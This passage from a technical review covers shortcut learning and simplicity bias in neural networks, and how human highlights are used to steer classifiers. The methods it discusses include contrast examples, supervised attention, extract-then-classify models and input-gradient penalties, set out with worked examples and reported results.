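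The example uses a linear model, and Hermann and colleagues found almost no bias in linear models. Neither feature in their data is perfectly predictive, so the error never disappears, and long training can bring a linear model to the best weights regardless of the features' scales. The error does disappear in the example, and the weights stay close to where the early steps put them.

Gradient starvation is one explanation of simplicity bias, the tendency of trained networks to rely on simple features even when complex ones would predict as well or better. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) reviews evidence that networks learn differences between class averages before finer statistics, and that language models' early predictions follow the frequencies of single words. It adds that the bias might actually be towards frequent patterns, which tend to be simple in natural data. Pezeshki and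 colleagues note that starving the weaker features may prevent overfitting if the dominant one still predicts the label at test time. A highlight affects this process only by changing which features compete.

### Examples that separate the proxy from the concept

Suppose the proxy points the wrong way in 1% of the examples. At the same moment in training, when the proxy contributes 4.95 to the score and the concept 0.05, the model gets all of these exceptions wrong, and $r$ is about 0.99 for them. Averaged over the data, the exceptions raise the concept's weight by $0.01\times0.99\approx0.0099$ per unit of step size, while the other 99% of the examples raise it by only $0.99\times0.0067\approx0.0066$. The exceptions therefore account for about 60% of the increase in the concept's weight. They also lower the proxy's weight by more than the other examples raise it, whereas in a dataset without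 exceptions, no example would lower it.

The number of exceptions a model needs depends on how much harder the concept is to extract. Lovering and colleagues measured this difficulty by training a probe on growing portions of a dataset and calculating how many bits it would take to transmit the feature's values with the probe's help. This number, the feature's description length, is small for features that a probe learns quickly.

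Lovering and colleagues trained a network on sequences of ten numbers. The proxy was the presence of the number 2, and the target feature, which determined the label, varied between runs. Each of the initial 200,000 training sequences contained both features or neither. The researchers then replaced between 0% and 50% of these with sequences that contained a 2 but lacked the target feature. When the target was the presence of the number 1, which is as easy to extract as the proxy, the network made no errors with only 0.1% of such sequences. When the target was a match between the first and last numbers, the target's description length was about a thousand times the proxy's, and the network still failed when such sequences made up a large share of the data.

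Pretrained language models behaved similarly. Lovering and colleagues built 20 datasets for judging whether a sentence is grammatical. In one, the correct rule was that the verb agrees with its subject, and the proxy was that the noun just before the verb is singular. For each dataset, they found the lowest share of exceptions at which a model became almost perfect. The more extractable the target was relative to the proxy, the fewer exceptions the model needed, with a rank correlation of −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5. When the target was easier to extract than the proxy, T5 could learn it without any exceptions. Lovering and colleagues say they have not shown that extractability causes a model to learn one feature over the other, only that the two are correlated. Testing causation would require changing how extractable a feature is before fine-tuning.

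The amount of data may also affect which feature the model learns. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) treats a learner as seeking the shortest total description of its training labels, counting both the rule it uses and the corrections for that rule's errors. Suppose the rule for the intended concept takes 500 bits more to describe than the rule for the proxy. If the proxy is wrong 10% of the time, correcting its errors takes about 0.47 bits per label, so the longer rule gives the shorter total description after roughly 1,070 examples. If the proxy is wrong 1% of the time, that takes about 6,200 examples. If it is never wrong in training, the proxy always gives the shorter description. Collecting more data therefore helps only if the data include correctly labelled examples where the proxy is wrong.

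### Larger and more recent models

Most of the experiments above date from 2018 to 2023 and used small networks or language models that are now old. Results from 2025 and 2026 suggest that scale weakens the bias toward simple features without removing it. *From What to How* (2025) found that CLIP, a family of models trained to match images with text, was more robust to spurious correlations than linear classifiers were, and that larger CLIP models did better than smaller ones. It also found more than 220 failures, some due to spurious visual cues. The bias does harm when the simple feature is the wrong one, but it can also help. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) found that fine-tuned CLIP models with a stronger simplicity bias did better on images from outside the training distribution.

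*Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) describes the same sequence in language models as in the numerical example. A model's loss drops once it picks up a familiar phrase or stylistic cue, even if it hasn't learned the features needed for reasoning. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) offers a similar explanation for what happens when developers train reasoning models to refuse harmful requests. Formatting and trigger words bring the loss down early, so little error remains to drive learning of what makes a request harmful. The paper presents this as an intuitive account of its training curves, which is weaker evidence than an experiment that manipulates availability.

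Changing the fine-tuning method doesn't seem to solve the problem. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extended the work of Lovering and colleagues to reinforcement learning. *FiLoRA* (2026) reports that predictions became unstable when researchers removed shortcut cues, whether they had fine-tuned the whole model, trained only small added matrices, or written a prompt. Prompts can help in some settings, though. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) found that a simple templated explanation could steer GPT-3 towards one of two rules when the examples in the prompt fit both equally well.

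### When the network encodes the concept but hardly uses it

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, examined networks that appeared to have learned the wrong feature. Their main example was Waterbirds, a dataset of land birds and water birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Only 240 of its 4,795 training images have a background that doesn't match the bird. A network trained on these images relied heavily on the background and got 73.8% right in its worst group (the combination of bird and background on which it did worst). Its worst-group accuracy was 93.7% when it was tested on the birds against plain grey. Even a network trained on no mismatched images scored 94% on grey, against 38.4% on land or water backgrounds.

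The networks had features for the birds and gave them too little weight. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore kept every layer except the last, which turns features into an answer, and fitted a new last layer on a small dataset with equal numbers from each group. In such a dataset the background is wrong for half of the images. They did the same for three other tasks:

| Task | Spurious feature | Worst group, before → after | Average, before → after |
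|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | background | 74.9% → 92.9% | 98.1% → 94.2% |
| Hair colour in photographs | gender | 46.9% → 88.3% | 95.3% → 91.3% |
| Entailment between sentences | negation words | 65.9% → 74.7% | 82.8% → 82.1% |
| Toxic comments | mentions of social groups | 55.6% → 70.1% | 92.1% → 87.2% |

The networks in the table had already trained on large general datasets, so some of the useful features may come from that training. But the result also held for networks trained from scratch on images with a handwritten digit on top and a harder picture below. When the digit predicted the label perfectly, these networks got 0% accuracy in their worst group. A new classifier trained on their features could still identify the lower picture with high accuracy if it showed another digit or a piece of clothing. This failed for photographs of cars and trucks, unless the digit had disagreed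 with the label in at least 1% of the training images.

Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that training usually preserves the harder feature unless the correlation is perfect and the gap in difficulty is extreme. Hermann and Lampinen found an exception in networks trained on strings of bits. The easy feature was far from perfectly predictive, yet probes could reliably recover the harder one, an exclusive-or, only when the network was using it, and nonlinear probes did little better. A network may also encode the harder feature only partially. When shape and texture conflicted, a standard image network classified by shape in 21% of cases. Fitting a new last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34%, but training the whole network on those images raised it to 81%. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) also tested last-layer retraining on medical data, in *Is Last Layer Re-Training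 Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, and found that the retrained models remained susceptible to spurious correlations.

*On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) offers a possible reason for the mixed results. In its experiments, the spurious feature came mostly from the earlier blocks, while the loss of the core feature happened mostly in the later ones. If a late block has discarded a feature, a new last layer can't recover it, although retraining from an earlier block might.

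If the network already encodes the concept, a modest number of well-chosen examples can correct the model by changing a few weights. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that masks of the relevant image region might also help determine which features the last layer uses. If no layer encodes the concept, a new last layer can only use proxies, so the remedy has to add something, such as further training of the lower layers, a different architecture or another input.

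### What takes over when a shortcut goes

When a highlight removes a shortcut that lies outside it, the training error rises again. The model then reduces the error by learning the features that remain inside the highlight, starting with the most available one. This can help it learn the intended concept if only the shortcut had prevented that. If a proxy in the highlight is easier to extract, the model learns the proxy first, as it did with "easily" in the match reports. Similarly, the survey *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024) cites a finding by Li and colleagues that reducing a model's reliance on one shortcut increases its reliance on others.

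More highlights won't reverse this, because both features lie inside them. Examples where the two features disagree might reverse it, but only if the model has the concept. If $x_c$ is removed from the numerical example and the 1% of exceptions are kept, the exceptions still push the proxy's weight down, but no other weight can replace it. Training settles where this push balances the upward push from the other 99% of examples, at a score of $\ln 99\approx4.6$. The model is then 99% confident in the label the proxy predicts and gets every exception wrong.

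## Highlights as margin constraints, attention targets and input masks

In the match reports, training held the model strictly to the highlighted clause. Practical training methods are usually looser, and how they use the highlight affects what a model without the concept learns. Some require only that the model lose confidence when the highlighted words disappear. Others push its internal weights towards those words, or hide the rest of the text. (Gradient penalties work on the unmarked elements and make the output less sensitive to them.)

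### Deleting the highlighted words

The contrast examples of Zaidan and colleagues, which are reviews with a highlighted passage deleted, rest on the idea that a good classifier should be less sure of the label once the passage is gone. Their classifier, a linear support vector machine, gives a review $x$ the score $w\cdot x$, where $w$ holds one weight per word. Let $y_i$ be $+1$ if review $x_i$ is positive and $-1$ if it is negative, and let $v_{ij}$ be the copy without the $j$th highlighted passage. Besides the usual requirement that $y_i(w\cdot x_i)$ be at least 1, training imposes

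$$y_i\,(w\cdot x_i-w\cdot v_{ij})\ \ge\ \mu\,(1-\xi_{ij}).$$

The margin $\mu$ is the confidence that the classifier should lose, and the slack $\xi_{ij}\ge 0$ measures how far it falls short of that. Training then minimises

$$\tfrac12\|w\|^2+C\sum_i\xi_i+C_{\text{contrast}}\sum_{i,j}\xi_{ij},$$

which penalises large weights, missed labels (through the slacks $\xi_i$) and missed contrasts.

With 1,600 training reviews, contrast examples raised accuracy on 200 test reviews from 88.5% to 92.2%, removing about a third of the errors. Accuracy was still 91.7% when only half of the training reviews had highlights. *Automatically Generating Annotator Rationales to Improve Sentiment Classification* (2010) later found that automatically generated highlights helped just as much as human ones, so the gain may come largely from locating the passages that express an opinion.

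The constraint holds less information than the passage does. The review and its copy have the same entry for every word outside the passage, so these entries cancel. They also cancel for any highlighted word that occurs elsewhere in the review, because the features record only whether a word is present. If $S_{ij}$ is the set of words that occur in the passage and nowhere else, the constraint becomes

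$$y_i\sum_{k\in S_{ij}}w_k\ \ge\ \mu_i\,(1-\xi_{ij}),$$

where $\mu_i$ is $\mu$ times a factor for the length of the review. A phrase has turned into a sum of separate word weights.

One sample highlight shown to annotators, from a negative review, was "A woman in peril. A confrontation. An explosion. The end. Yawn. Yawn. Yawn." The reviewer is mocking a predictable plot. If the highlight's content words occur nowhere else in the review, the smallest weights that satisfy the constraint are equal for all of them. The highlight therefore pushes "woman" down as far as "yawn", and the correction has to come from other reviews. Another sample complained of a film that "makes watching Eddie Murphy a tedious experience". The complaint works because Murphy is usually fun to watch, but under the constraint his name becomes evidence against a film.

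Irony can also make highlights contradict one another. Suppose that annotators highlight "triumph" in 30 positive reviews, where it is sincere, and in 10 negative ones, where it is sarcastic, and that the difference contains no other word. Ignoring the factor for length, the sincere highlights require $w\ge\mu$ and the sarcastic ones require $-w\ge\mu$. At $w=0$ every constraint has a slack of 1, for a total of 40. At $w=\mu$ the sincere constraints hold and each sarcastic one has a slack of 2, for a total of 20. Unless the penalty on large weights dominates, training gives "triumph" a positive weight and treats the sarcastic highlights just as it would treat annotation errors. Zaidan and colleagues recommend a lower $C_{\text{contrast}}$ when the contrasts are noisy, but that also weakens the highlights the model can use.

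In the match reports, a bag-of-words model can fully satisfy 900 of the 1,000 contrast constraints without using word order. It needs weights for "Reds", "beat" and "Blues" that sum to $-\mu$, and a weight of $2\mu$ for "easily". Deleting the clause then lowers the model's confidence by the required amount for the 450 wins with "easily" and the 450 defeats without it. The weight of "celebrations" appears in none of the constraints, because the word stays in the text when the clause is deleted. Contrast examples require the model's prediction to depend on the highlighted words, but they don't prevent the model from using anything else.

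For film reviews this leniency was probably an advantage. When Zaidan and colleagues trained ordinary classifiers on the reviews without the highlighted passages, accuracy fell significantly, but it fell further when they trained on the highlighted passages alone, so the unmarked text evidently held useful evidence too. The highlights in these reviews also suit a model that adds up evidence from separate words. In a 2020 study, Carton and colleagues deleted random words from highlights and tracked the confidence of RoBERTa, a more thoroughly trained version of BERT. Confidence fell slowly on film reviews, which they attribute to redundancy, since many of the words were evidence on their own. It fell quickly on e-SNLI, because the prediction depended on several words together. The gain to 92.2% is therefore weak evidence about tasks in which only the combination of words determines the label.

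Zaidan and Eisner tried to determine more carefully how much each word in a highlight contributes to the label. They trained the classifier together with a model of the annotator. One part of that model captures how strongly a word's weight in the classifier attracts a highlight, and the other captures habits such as finishing a phrase. The classifier then doesn't need to give weight to a word that the annotator marked only to complete a phrase. With 100 training reviews from each of four annotators, this raised accuracy by 3 to 6 percentage points over a classifier trained on labels alone. Contrast examples gained 1 to 3 points over their own labels-only baseline.

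The annotators' highlights also reflected a concept the classifier lacked. In the development data, highlights began at words such as "no", "not" and "very" more than twice as often as at the average word. People were marking negated and intensified phrases, which separate word weights cannot represent. Zaidan and Eisner's model could record this only as a tendency for highlights to start at certain words, in a part of the model that is not used to classify new reviews.

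A neural network can in principle treat "not gripping" as a unit. Ghasemi Madani and Minervini (2023), in *REFER*, carry contrast examples over to such networks with the loss

$$\max\big(-m,\ \ell(x)-\ell(x\setminus r)\big)+m,$$

where $\ell$ is the ordinary classification loss and $x\setminus r$ is the text without the selected words $r$, which a second network picks after training on human highlights. The loss reaches zero when removing the words raises the classification loss by at least $m$. That can happen because the intended concept has gone from the text or because a proxy has, and the formula is the same in both cases.

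### Training attention to match the highlight

Attention is a step in which a network averages the vectors that represent parts of its input, using weights it computes from that input. Supervised attention trains those weights to agree with the highlight. Strout, Zhang and Mooney tested an early version on Zaidan's film reviews in *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?* (2019). Their network weighted each sentence by its estimated probability of containing a highlight. It classified 90.0% of the reviews correctly, against 88.5% for a network that learned its weights from the labels and 86.0% for one without attention weights. The gain over learned weights amounts to three of the 200 test reviews, and Strout and colleagues took the best of several training runs.

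Strout and colleagues also showed people the three sentences that each network weighted most heavily. For reviews that both networks had classified correctly, the judges preferred the justification from the network trained on highlights 43% of the time and the other network's 20% of the time. For reviews that both got wrong, the network trained on highlights tended to pick sentences that supported the wrong label, although Strout and colleagues call their sample too small to be conclusive. A network can learn to produce convincing explanations by finding opinionated sentences, without learning how the opinions in a review combine to determine its label.

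Transformers, the type of network behind BERT and later language models, attend to individual tokens (words or pieces of words). Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, add a second term to the usual loss:

$$\ell(y,\hat y)+\text{BCE}(a,\hat a).$$

Here $a$ is the mask, where 1 means relevant, and $\hat a$ is the last layer's attention weights. The second term is a binary cross-entropy, which grows as the weights move away from the mask.

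Attention weights normally sum to 1. If the mask marks $k$ tokens, the lowest possible attention loss therefore gives each of them a weight of $1/k$ and all other tokens zero. For "Reds beat Blues", each word gets a third. In a network with a single attention layer and no information about position, the average is then

$$h=\tfrac13\,(u_{\text{Reds}}+u_{\text{beat}}+u_{\text{Blues}}),$$

where each $u$ is the vector for one word. "Blues beat Reds" gives the same $h$. The attention loss is as low as it can be, and the result of the match has disappeared from the network.

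Real transformers receive position information, so they can use word order. But they can leak information in the same way as masked image networks. The word "celebrations" can influence the output through the last-layer vector for "beat" even when all the attention stays on the clause.

Kamp and colleagues tested the method on 14 task versions built from six datasets. The tasks included recognising arguments, judging film-review excerpts, comparing the sentence pairs in e-SNLI and detecting whether a sentence contains a certain kind of name or phrase. They trained four models three times each on every task. BERT (110 million parameters) and ModernBERT (149 million) process text in both directions, while GPT-Neo (125 million) and Pythia (160 million) process it from left to right. All four are very small by 2025 standards. The table gives the ratio of the F1 score (a measure that penalises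 both false alarms and misses) with attention supervision to the score without it.

| | BERT | Pythia | ModernBERT | GPT-Neo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments, familiar topics | 1.01 | 0.93 | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| Arguments, new topics | 1.14 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Film-review excerpts | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.00 |
| e-SNLI | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Tasks with a gain, of 14 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| Gains consistent across runs | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

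Of the 56 combinations of model and task, 27 improved on average, and only 10 did so consistently. BERT had the clearest success on arguments about new topics, where attention supervision raised its score from 0.69 to about 0.79, close to the 0.81 it scored on familiar topics without highlights. Argument classifiers tend to learn the vocabulary of their training topics, and the highlights may have made BERT rely less on it. But the same highlights did not help the other three models on this task.

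When a highlight brings no gain, Kamp and colleagues suggest that it was redundant, because the model already relied on similar words, or that it steered the model away from shortcuts that had been raising its score. The second explanation applies to the bag-of-words model when it loses "celebrations". A missing concept would be a third explanation, and F1 scores alone can't distinguish the three.

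Kamp and colleagues also trained each model to predict which tokens an annotator had highlighted. On e-SNLI, BERT scored 0.84 at this, against 0.70 for giving every token the more common label, yet attention supervision didn't make it better at comparing the sentences. A model can evidently learn where people mark a sentence pair without learning the relation that the marks point to. If highlights determined which function a model learned, separately trained copies should also agree more often. Their agreement rose on 10 of the 14 tasks for BERT and on 8 for Pythia.

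Kamp and colleagues measured sufficiency as the model's confidence on the full text minus its confidence on the highlighted tokens alone. A value near zero means the model is about as confident with the highlight alone as with the full text. They expected attention supervision to bring the values closer to zero, but the values moved further away or became more spread out, so training the models to attend to the highlight in the last layer had not taught them to classify from it.

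Kamp and colleagues had also expected highlights with low values to be the most useful for training, but found no such pattern. Instead, models tended to predict correctly on examples with high values, and on new argument topics BERT was correct on every example with a value above 0.5. This is partly arithmetic, because if confidence in the correct one of two labels falls by more than 0.5, it must have started above 0.5, so the model's original answer was correct. They conclude that the measure reflects the influence of the surrounding text more than the quality of the highlight, and rename it "contextual impact".

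### Selecting words before classifying

An extract-then-classify model consists of two networks. The extractor $e$ reads the whole text and selects some of the tokens, and the classifier $c$ predicts the label from the selection. Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021), in *What to Learn, and How*, built both from BERT and trained them together:

$$\hat\alpha=e(x),\qquad \hat y=c\big(m(x,\hat\alpha)\big),\qquad \mathcal L=\ell(y,\hat y)+\frac{\lambda}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\ell(\alpha_i,\hat\alpha_i).$$

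The human mask $\alpha$ has a 1 for each relevant token, $m$ replaces each token the extractor omits with a blank, and $L$ is the length of the text. The second term of the loss rewards the extractor for reproducing the highlight.

If the extractor reproduced the highlight perfectly, the classifier would be in the same position as the model held strictly to the clause. A classifier that couldn't represent word order would rely on "easily". In practice, the selection can leak information. An extractor could select one extra token whenever "celebrations" occurred, and the classifier could learn to treat the extra token as a sign of a win. In a 300-token report, the loss for that token has a weight of only 1/300 in the average.

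Carton and colleagues observed that some highlighted tokens help more than others, as do some whole highlights, but the standard loss treats them all alike. They tried four changes. The first penalises the extractor more for missing a relevant token than for adding an irrelevant one. The second has it select whole sentences. The third, "importance embeddings", gives the classifier the full text with each token tagged as important or unimportant. The fourth, selective supervision, ignores any highlight from which the classifier can't predict the right label.

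They tested the changes on FEVER, e-SNLI and MultiRC, a dataset of passages with questions and candidate answers to mark as true or false. One MultiRC passage says that Susan calls all her friends and that she has five. An extractor trained without human highlights missed this information, and the classifier rejected the correct answer to how many people Susan called. The classifier accepted that answer when it received only the sentences highlighted by a person.

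| Accuracy | BERT on the full text | Standard loss with highlights | Best variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | 68.1% | 67.0% | 71.2% |
| FEVER | 90.2% | 90.7% | 91.5% |
| e-SNLI | 89.7% | 87.8% | 90.1% |

The standard loss lowered accuracy on two of the three datasets. The best variants beat ordinary BERT on all three, though the difference on e-SNLI was not statistically significant. Carton and colleagues compared 72 variants each for MultiRC and FEVER and 36 for e-SNLI, so selection probably explains part of the best scores. The best variant on each dataset used importance embeddings, which mark the highlighted text without hiding the rest. The classifiers could therefore still use shortcuts outside the highlights.

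The heavier penalty for missed tokens had the largest average effect on accuracy. On MultiRC, the best variant selected 78% of the tokens that people had highlighted, up from 53% with the standard loss. A separate test supports penalizing missed tokens more heavily. Carton and colleagues gave an ordinary BERT model only the human highlights from MultiRC, which worked better than the full text until about 40% of their tokens had been randomly deleted. Adding the same number of irrelevant tokens did much less damage.

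### When a highlight is enough for a person but not for a model

The annotator could see the contradiction from the highlighted words "sits" and "laying" alone, but the model got it wrong from the same two words. Carton and colleagues found in 2020 that human highlights were often insufficient for the models they tested across six datasets. On five of the six, highlights were less sufficient for RoBERTa than for logistic regression or a random forest, which are much simpler and less accurate.

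If missing concepts were the main cause, the simpler models should have fared worst, since they can represent less. A highlight can also be perfectly sufficient for a model that has only a proxy for the concept. For example, a bag-of-words model that relies on "easily" is exactly as confident about the clause as about the full report. A model that gives every text the same answer with the same confidence also gets a perfect score. Carton and colleagues therefore propose comparing the result with the model's confidence on an empty text. By that standard, highlights for comments without a personal attack were barely more informative than no text. So a high score doesn't show that the model has the annotator's concept, and a low score has several possible causes.

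A highlight can leave the model with an ungrammatical fragment, unlike anything it trained on. In MultiRC and FEVER, people highlighted whole sentences. BERT's accuracy on MultiRC was 74% with the highlights alone and 68% with the full text, and on FEVER it was 89% and 90%. In e-SNLI, where people highlighted words, accuracy dropped from 90% with the full text to 74% with the highlights. When Carton and colleagues trained the classifier on highlighted text as well, it scored nearly 100% on the e-SNLI highlights, so much of the drop came from the unfamiliar format. But the near-perfect score probably reflects a leak. Neutral pairs have no highlights in the premise, so a model can learn to rule out that label whenever it sees a highlighted word there, without understanding either sentence.

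Fragmented input can't explain every failure. In the 2020 study, RoBERTa did no better on highlights than on full texts for film-review excerpts and comments with personal attacks, even after training on highlights alone. Kamp and colleagues got similar sufficiency values whether they removed the other words or replaced them with blanks.

Some highlights are incomplete. To support the claim that the album *No Way Out* appeared in 1997, an annotator marked the release date but left out the album's title, and RoBERTa's sufficiency score was close to zero. A person who saw only the marked text couldn't have confirmed the claim either. Kamp and colleagues found a related effect in a dataset of hateful posts, where training on every word any annotator had marked usually worked better than training on only the words all of them had marked.

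Annotators also differ in style and make mistakes. When Zaidan and Eisner trained a classifier on one person's highlights with a model of another person's habits, accuracy was usually 2 to 4 points lower than with a model of the right person's habits, but in most cases still above the baseline. Selective supervision, which discards highlights that lead to a wrong prediction, made no significant difference on MultiRC and lowered accuracy on FEVER and e-SNLI. It should have helped if bad highlights were the main obstacle, but Carton and colleagues suspect that it left too little training data, so the result is only weak evidence against that explanation.

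The MultiRC figures give a rough idea of how many errors omitted text does not fully explain. BERT answered 26% of the examples incorrectly when it had only the highlight. With the full text, it answered 27% of these correctly, or about 7% of all examples. It was wrong both times on the other 19%. Omitted text can't fully explain those errors, because BERT also failed with the full passage, and the highlights consist of complete sentences. Some of these examples may have wrong labels, or an incomplete highlight together with a distracting passage. The rest are the most likely to involve concepts that BERT lacked.

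An example from FEVER illustrates the difficulty. The claim is that Legendary Entertainment is a subsidiary of Warner Bros. According to the text, the two companies agreed to produce films together, and Legendary has belonged to the Wanda Group since 2016. The annotator did not highlight the part about Wanda. The best variant's extractor did select it, but its classifier still labeled the claim as supported. Perhaps BERT had not learned that belonging to one company normally rules out being a subsidiary of an unrelated one, or it may have been able to infer this but relied on the names shared by the claim and the text.

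## Penalties on input gradients

Deleting highlighted words, training attention and selecting words all leave a network able to use the rest of the input. Ross and colleagues restrict that use directly. Someone marks the elements that should not matter, and training penalises the network if a small change in them would change its output.

The input gradient measures that response. The mask $A$ works the opposite way from those in the last section: $A_{nd}=1$ means that element $d$ of example $n$ is irrelevant. Let $y_{nk}$ be 1 if $k$ is the correct class for example $n$ and 0 otherwise, let $\hat y_{nk}$ be the probability that the network gives to class $k$, and let $\theta_i$ be the network's weights. Training minimises

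$$-\sum_{n,k}y_{nk}\log\hat y_{nk}\;+\;\lambda_1\sum_{n,d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k\log\hat y_{nk}\Big)^2+\;\lambda_2\sum_i\theta_i^2 .$$

The first term, which Ross and colleagues label "right answers", is the cross-entropy. The second, "right reasons", is the gradient penalty. Multiplying by $A_{nd}$ removes the relevant elements from the sum, and squaring makes positive and negative slopes count equally. The third is an ordinary penalty on large weights.

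The second term uses log probabilities because they worked best in practice, and sums them over the classes because this made training slightly more stable. If there are two classes and the network gives one of them a score $f$ and probability $p=1/(1+e^{-f})$, the derivative inside the brackets is $(1-2p)\,\partial f/\partial x_{nd}$. The penalty is zero when $p=1/2$ and approaches the squared derivative of the score as $p$ approaches 0 or 1. An untrained network that gives both classes about the same probability therefore gets almost no penalty, whichever inputs it responds to.

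Ross and colleagues chose not to require large gradients on the relevant elements, because those gradients should be small when an example is far from the decision boundary. If a review contains twenty words of praise, removing one should barely change the prediction. The target gradient for an irrelevant element is zero, but nobody knows in advance how large the gradient on a relevant one should be. Ross and colleagues also preferred a penalty to deleting the elements marked irrelevant, since human masks can be imprecise.

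The usual way to choose $\lambda_1$ is to pick the value that gives the best accuracy on held-out data, but if those data contain the same shortcut, that value may leave the shortcut in place. Ross and colleagues recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the first two terms are about equally large, which meant 1,000 in most of their experiments. Changing this value by a factor of ten made little difference. With a far larger value, the labels stopped mattering and the network did no better than guessing.

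### Every function of the relevant elements scores zero

Suppose that a network's output depends only on the elements with $A_{nd}=0$, so that $\log\hat y_{nk}=g_k(x_{\text{relevant}})$ for some functions $g_k$. Changing an irrelevant element then changes nothing:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k g_k(x_{\text{relevant}})=0\quad\text{whenever }A_{nd}=1 .$$

The penalty is zero for every choice of $g_k$. Its gradient with respect to the weights is also zero, because the derivative of a square is zero wherever the squared quantity is zero. In the match reports, a model that uses word order, one that relies on "easily" and one that always answers 50% all have a penalty of zero, so the penalty doesn't favor any of them.

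The mask can also select only elements of the input. Ross and colleagues note that if those elements mean little individually, as with pixels or the components of a word vector, the mask may be hard to specify. In the photographs of buntings and grosbeaks, no mask could exclude the beak's colour while keeping its size.

Even when an input feature has a clear meaning, marking it irrelevant may be wrong. Ross and colleagues describe a model that learned from hospital records that asthma lowers the risk for patients with pneumonia. Asthma raises the risk, but the patients with asthma had received better care. Marking the asthma column as irrelevant would remove the dangerous rule but leave the model treating asthma as harmless. The doctor's concept is risk without special care, which the outcomes in the training data don't measure. Ross and colleagues suggest that later versions of the method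 might specify whether a feature should raise or lower the prediction, which would at least let the doctor state the right direction.

### A network that could learn either rule

The method succeeds most clearly in an experiment on small images that two rules classify equally well. Each image has 5 by 5 pixels in four colours. In one class, the four corner pixels are the same colour and the three middle pixels of the top row are all different colours. In the other class, neither is true.

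A network with two hidden layers trained on labels alone learned the corner rule whatever its random starting weights. When Ross and colleagues added masks marking the corners as irrelevant, it learned the top-row rule instead. This required masks for about 1,000 images, or 5% of the data, but 50 were enough if every training batch included some images with masks. Over a wide range of penalty strengths and numbers of masks, the network mixed the two rules.

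Ross and colleagues then penalised both rules, and accuracy fell to the level of guessing. They warn that this accuracy is hard to interpret because they had raised $\lambda_1$ to a million, but the gradients no longer showed any clear rule. The penalised network was like the bag-of-words model whose highlighted clause never contains "easily".

Marking only the corners as irrelevant, which forced the switch, made the network less accurate than training on labels alone until the training set was large enough. When all pixels except the corners were marked, it reached 95% accuracy from fewer than 100 images, compared with almost 10,000 with labels alone. Ross and colleagues suggest that the top-row rule is harder to learn, since four corners can match in 4 ways while three pixels can differ in 24. But marking everything except the three top-row pixels did help. Marking only the corners leaves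 the network to find the top-row rule among the other 21 pixels, 18 of which are noise.

### Decoy digits and the search for other explanations

For a larger test, Ross and colleagues altered MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They put a 4-by-4-pixel grey square in a random corner of each image. In the training images, the square's brightness was $255-25y$ on a scale from 0 to 255, where $y$ is the digit, so the brightness alone identified the digit. In the test images, the brightness was random.

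| Training | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MNIST, labels alone | 98% | 96% |
| Decoy MNIST, labels alone | 99.6% | 55% |
| Decoy MNIST, squares marked irrelevant | not given | matches ordinary MNIST (about 96%) |

The penalty thus recovered almost all the performance lost because of the decoy. The conditions were favourable, because the network could already recognise digits from their shapes, the decoy was separate from the digit, and the masks covered the decoy exactly.

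Often nobody knows which elements to mark, so Ross and colleagues propose a procedure called find-another-explanation. It first trains a network without a mask. For each example, it then marks every element whose gradient is at least a set fraction (often 0.67) of the largest one, and trains a new network with a penalty on the gradients of those elements. Each further round adds to the mask. This produces a series of networks that predict well for different reasons, and an expert chooses among them.

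On Decoy MNIST, one round restored ordinary accuracy without any human mask, although some networks began to use the grey squares again in the last round. The procedure also worked on a table that combined tumour measurements with unrelated iris measurements. The first network relied heavily on the iris measurements, and later networks did better on test data that lacked them. On newsgroup messages about atheism and Christianity, test accuracy was unstable from round to round.

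Ross (2018), in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, describes a simple case where the procedure fails. One class of points lies in the upper right quadrant of a plane and the other in the lower left, so either coordinate is enough to separate them. The first network draws a diagonal boundary. Both coordinates then have large gradients, the mask covers everything, and the next round only makes the network smoother. Ross instead trains the two networks together and penalises the squared cosine of the angle between their gradients $v$ and $w$,

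$$\frac{(v\cdot w)^2}{\|v\|^2\,\|w\|^2},$$

which is zero when the gradients are perpendicular. This produced one vertical and one horizontal boundary.

The change may also matter for proxies. If the first network classifies birds by beak colour, the original procedure marks the beak's pixels, which also discourages the next network from using beak size. Two rules that use the same pixels can still have perpendicular gradients, so joint training could in principle separate them, but only if the network can compute both. If it can't, the expert would be choosing among proxies.

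### Flat at every training point

A gradient penalty can also fail when the network has the right concept available, because it constrains the slope only at the training examples. Suppose that $x$ is 1 if a report contains "celebrations" and 0 if it doesn't, and that a network computes

$$f(x)=3x^2-2x^3 .$$

The function's slope is $6x(1-x)$, which is zero at both 0 and 1, so the penalty is zero even though the output rises from 0 to 1 when the word appears. A linear model has the same slope everywhere, so its penalty can't be zero if the word changes its output.

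The same trick is possible on Decoy MNIST. Its grey squares take only ten shades in training, 25 levels apart. A staircase function, flat at each shade and steep between them, could identify every digit from its square's shade without incurring any gradient penalty. The test accuracy shows that the network didn't learn such a function, but the gradient penalty alone doesn't explain why. A staircase needs abrupt changes of slope and therefore large weights, which the third term of the loss discourages.

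Heo and colleagues argue that this dependence on smoothness is general. They analyse a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which nearby inputs tend to have similar outputs. A length scale for each input determines how far one must move before the output can change much. In their setting, $x_1$ is relevant, $x_2$ is irrelevant, and the function has zero slope along $x_2$ at every training point. The inverse square of each length scale has an average of $\alpha/\beta$. Their theorem states that moving a distance $\delta$ along the irrelevant direction changes the function by at least

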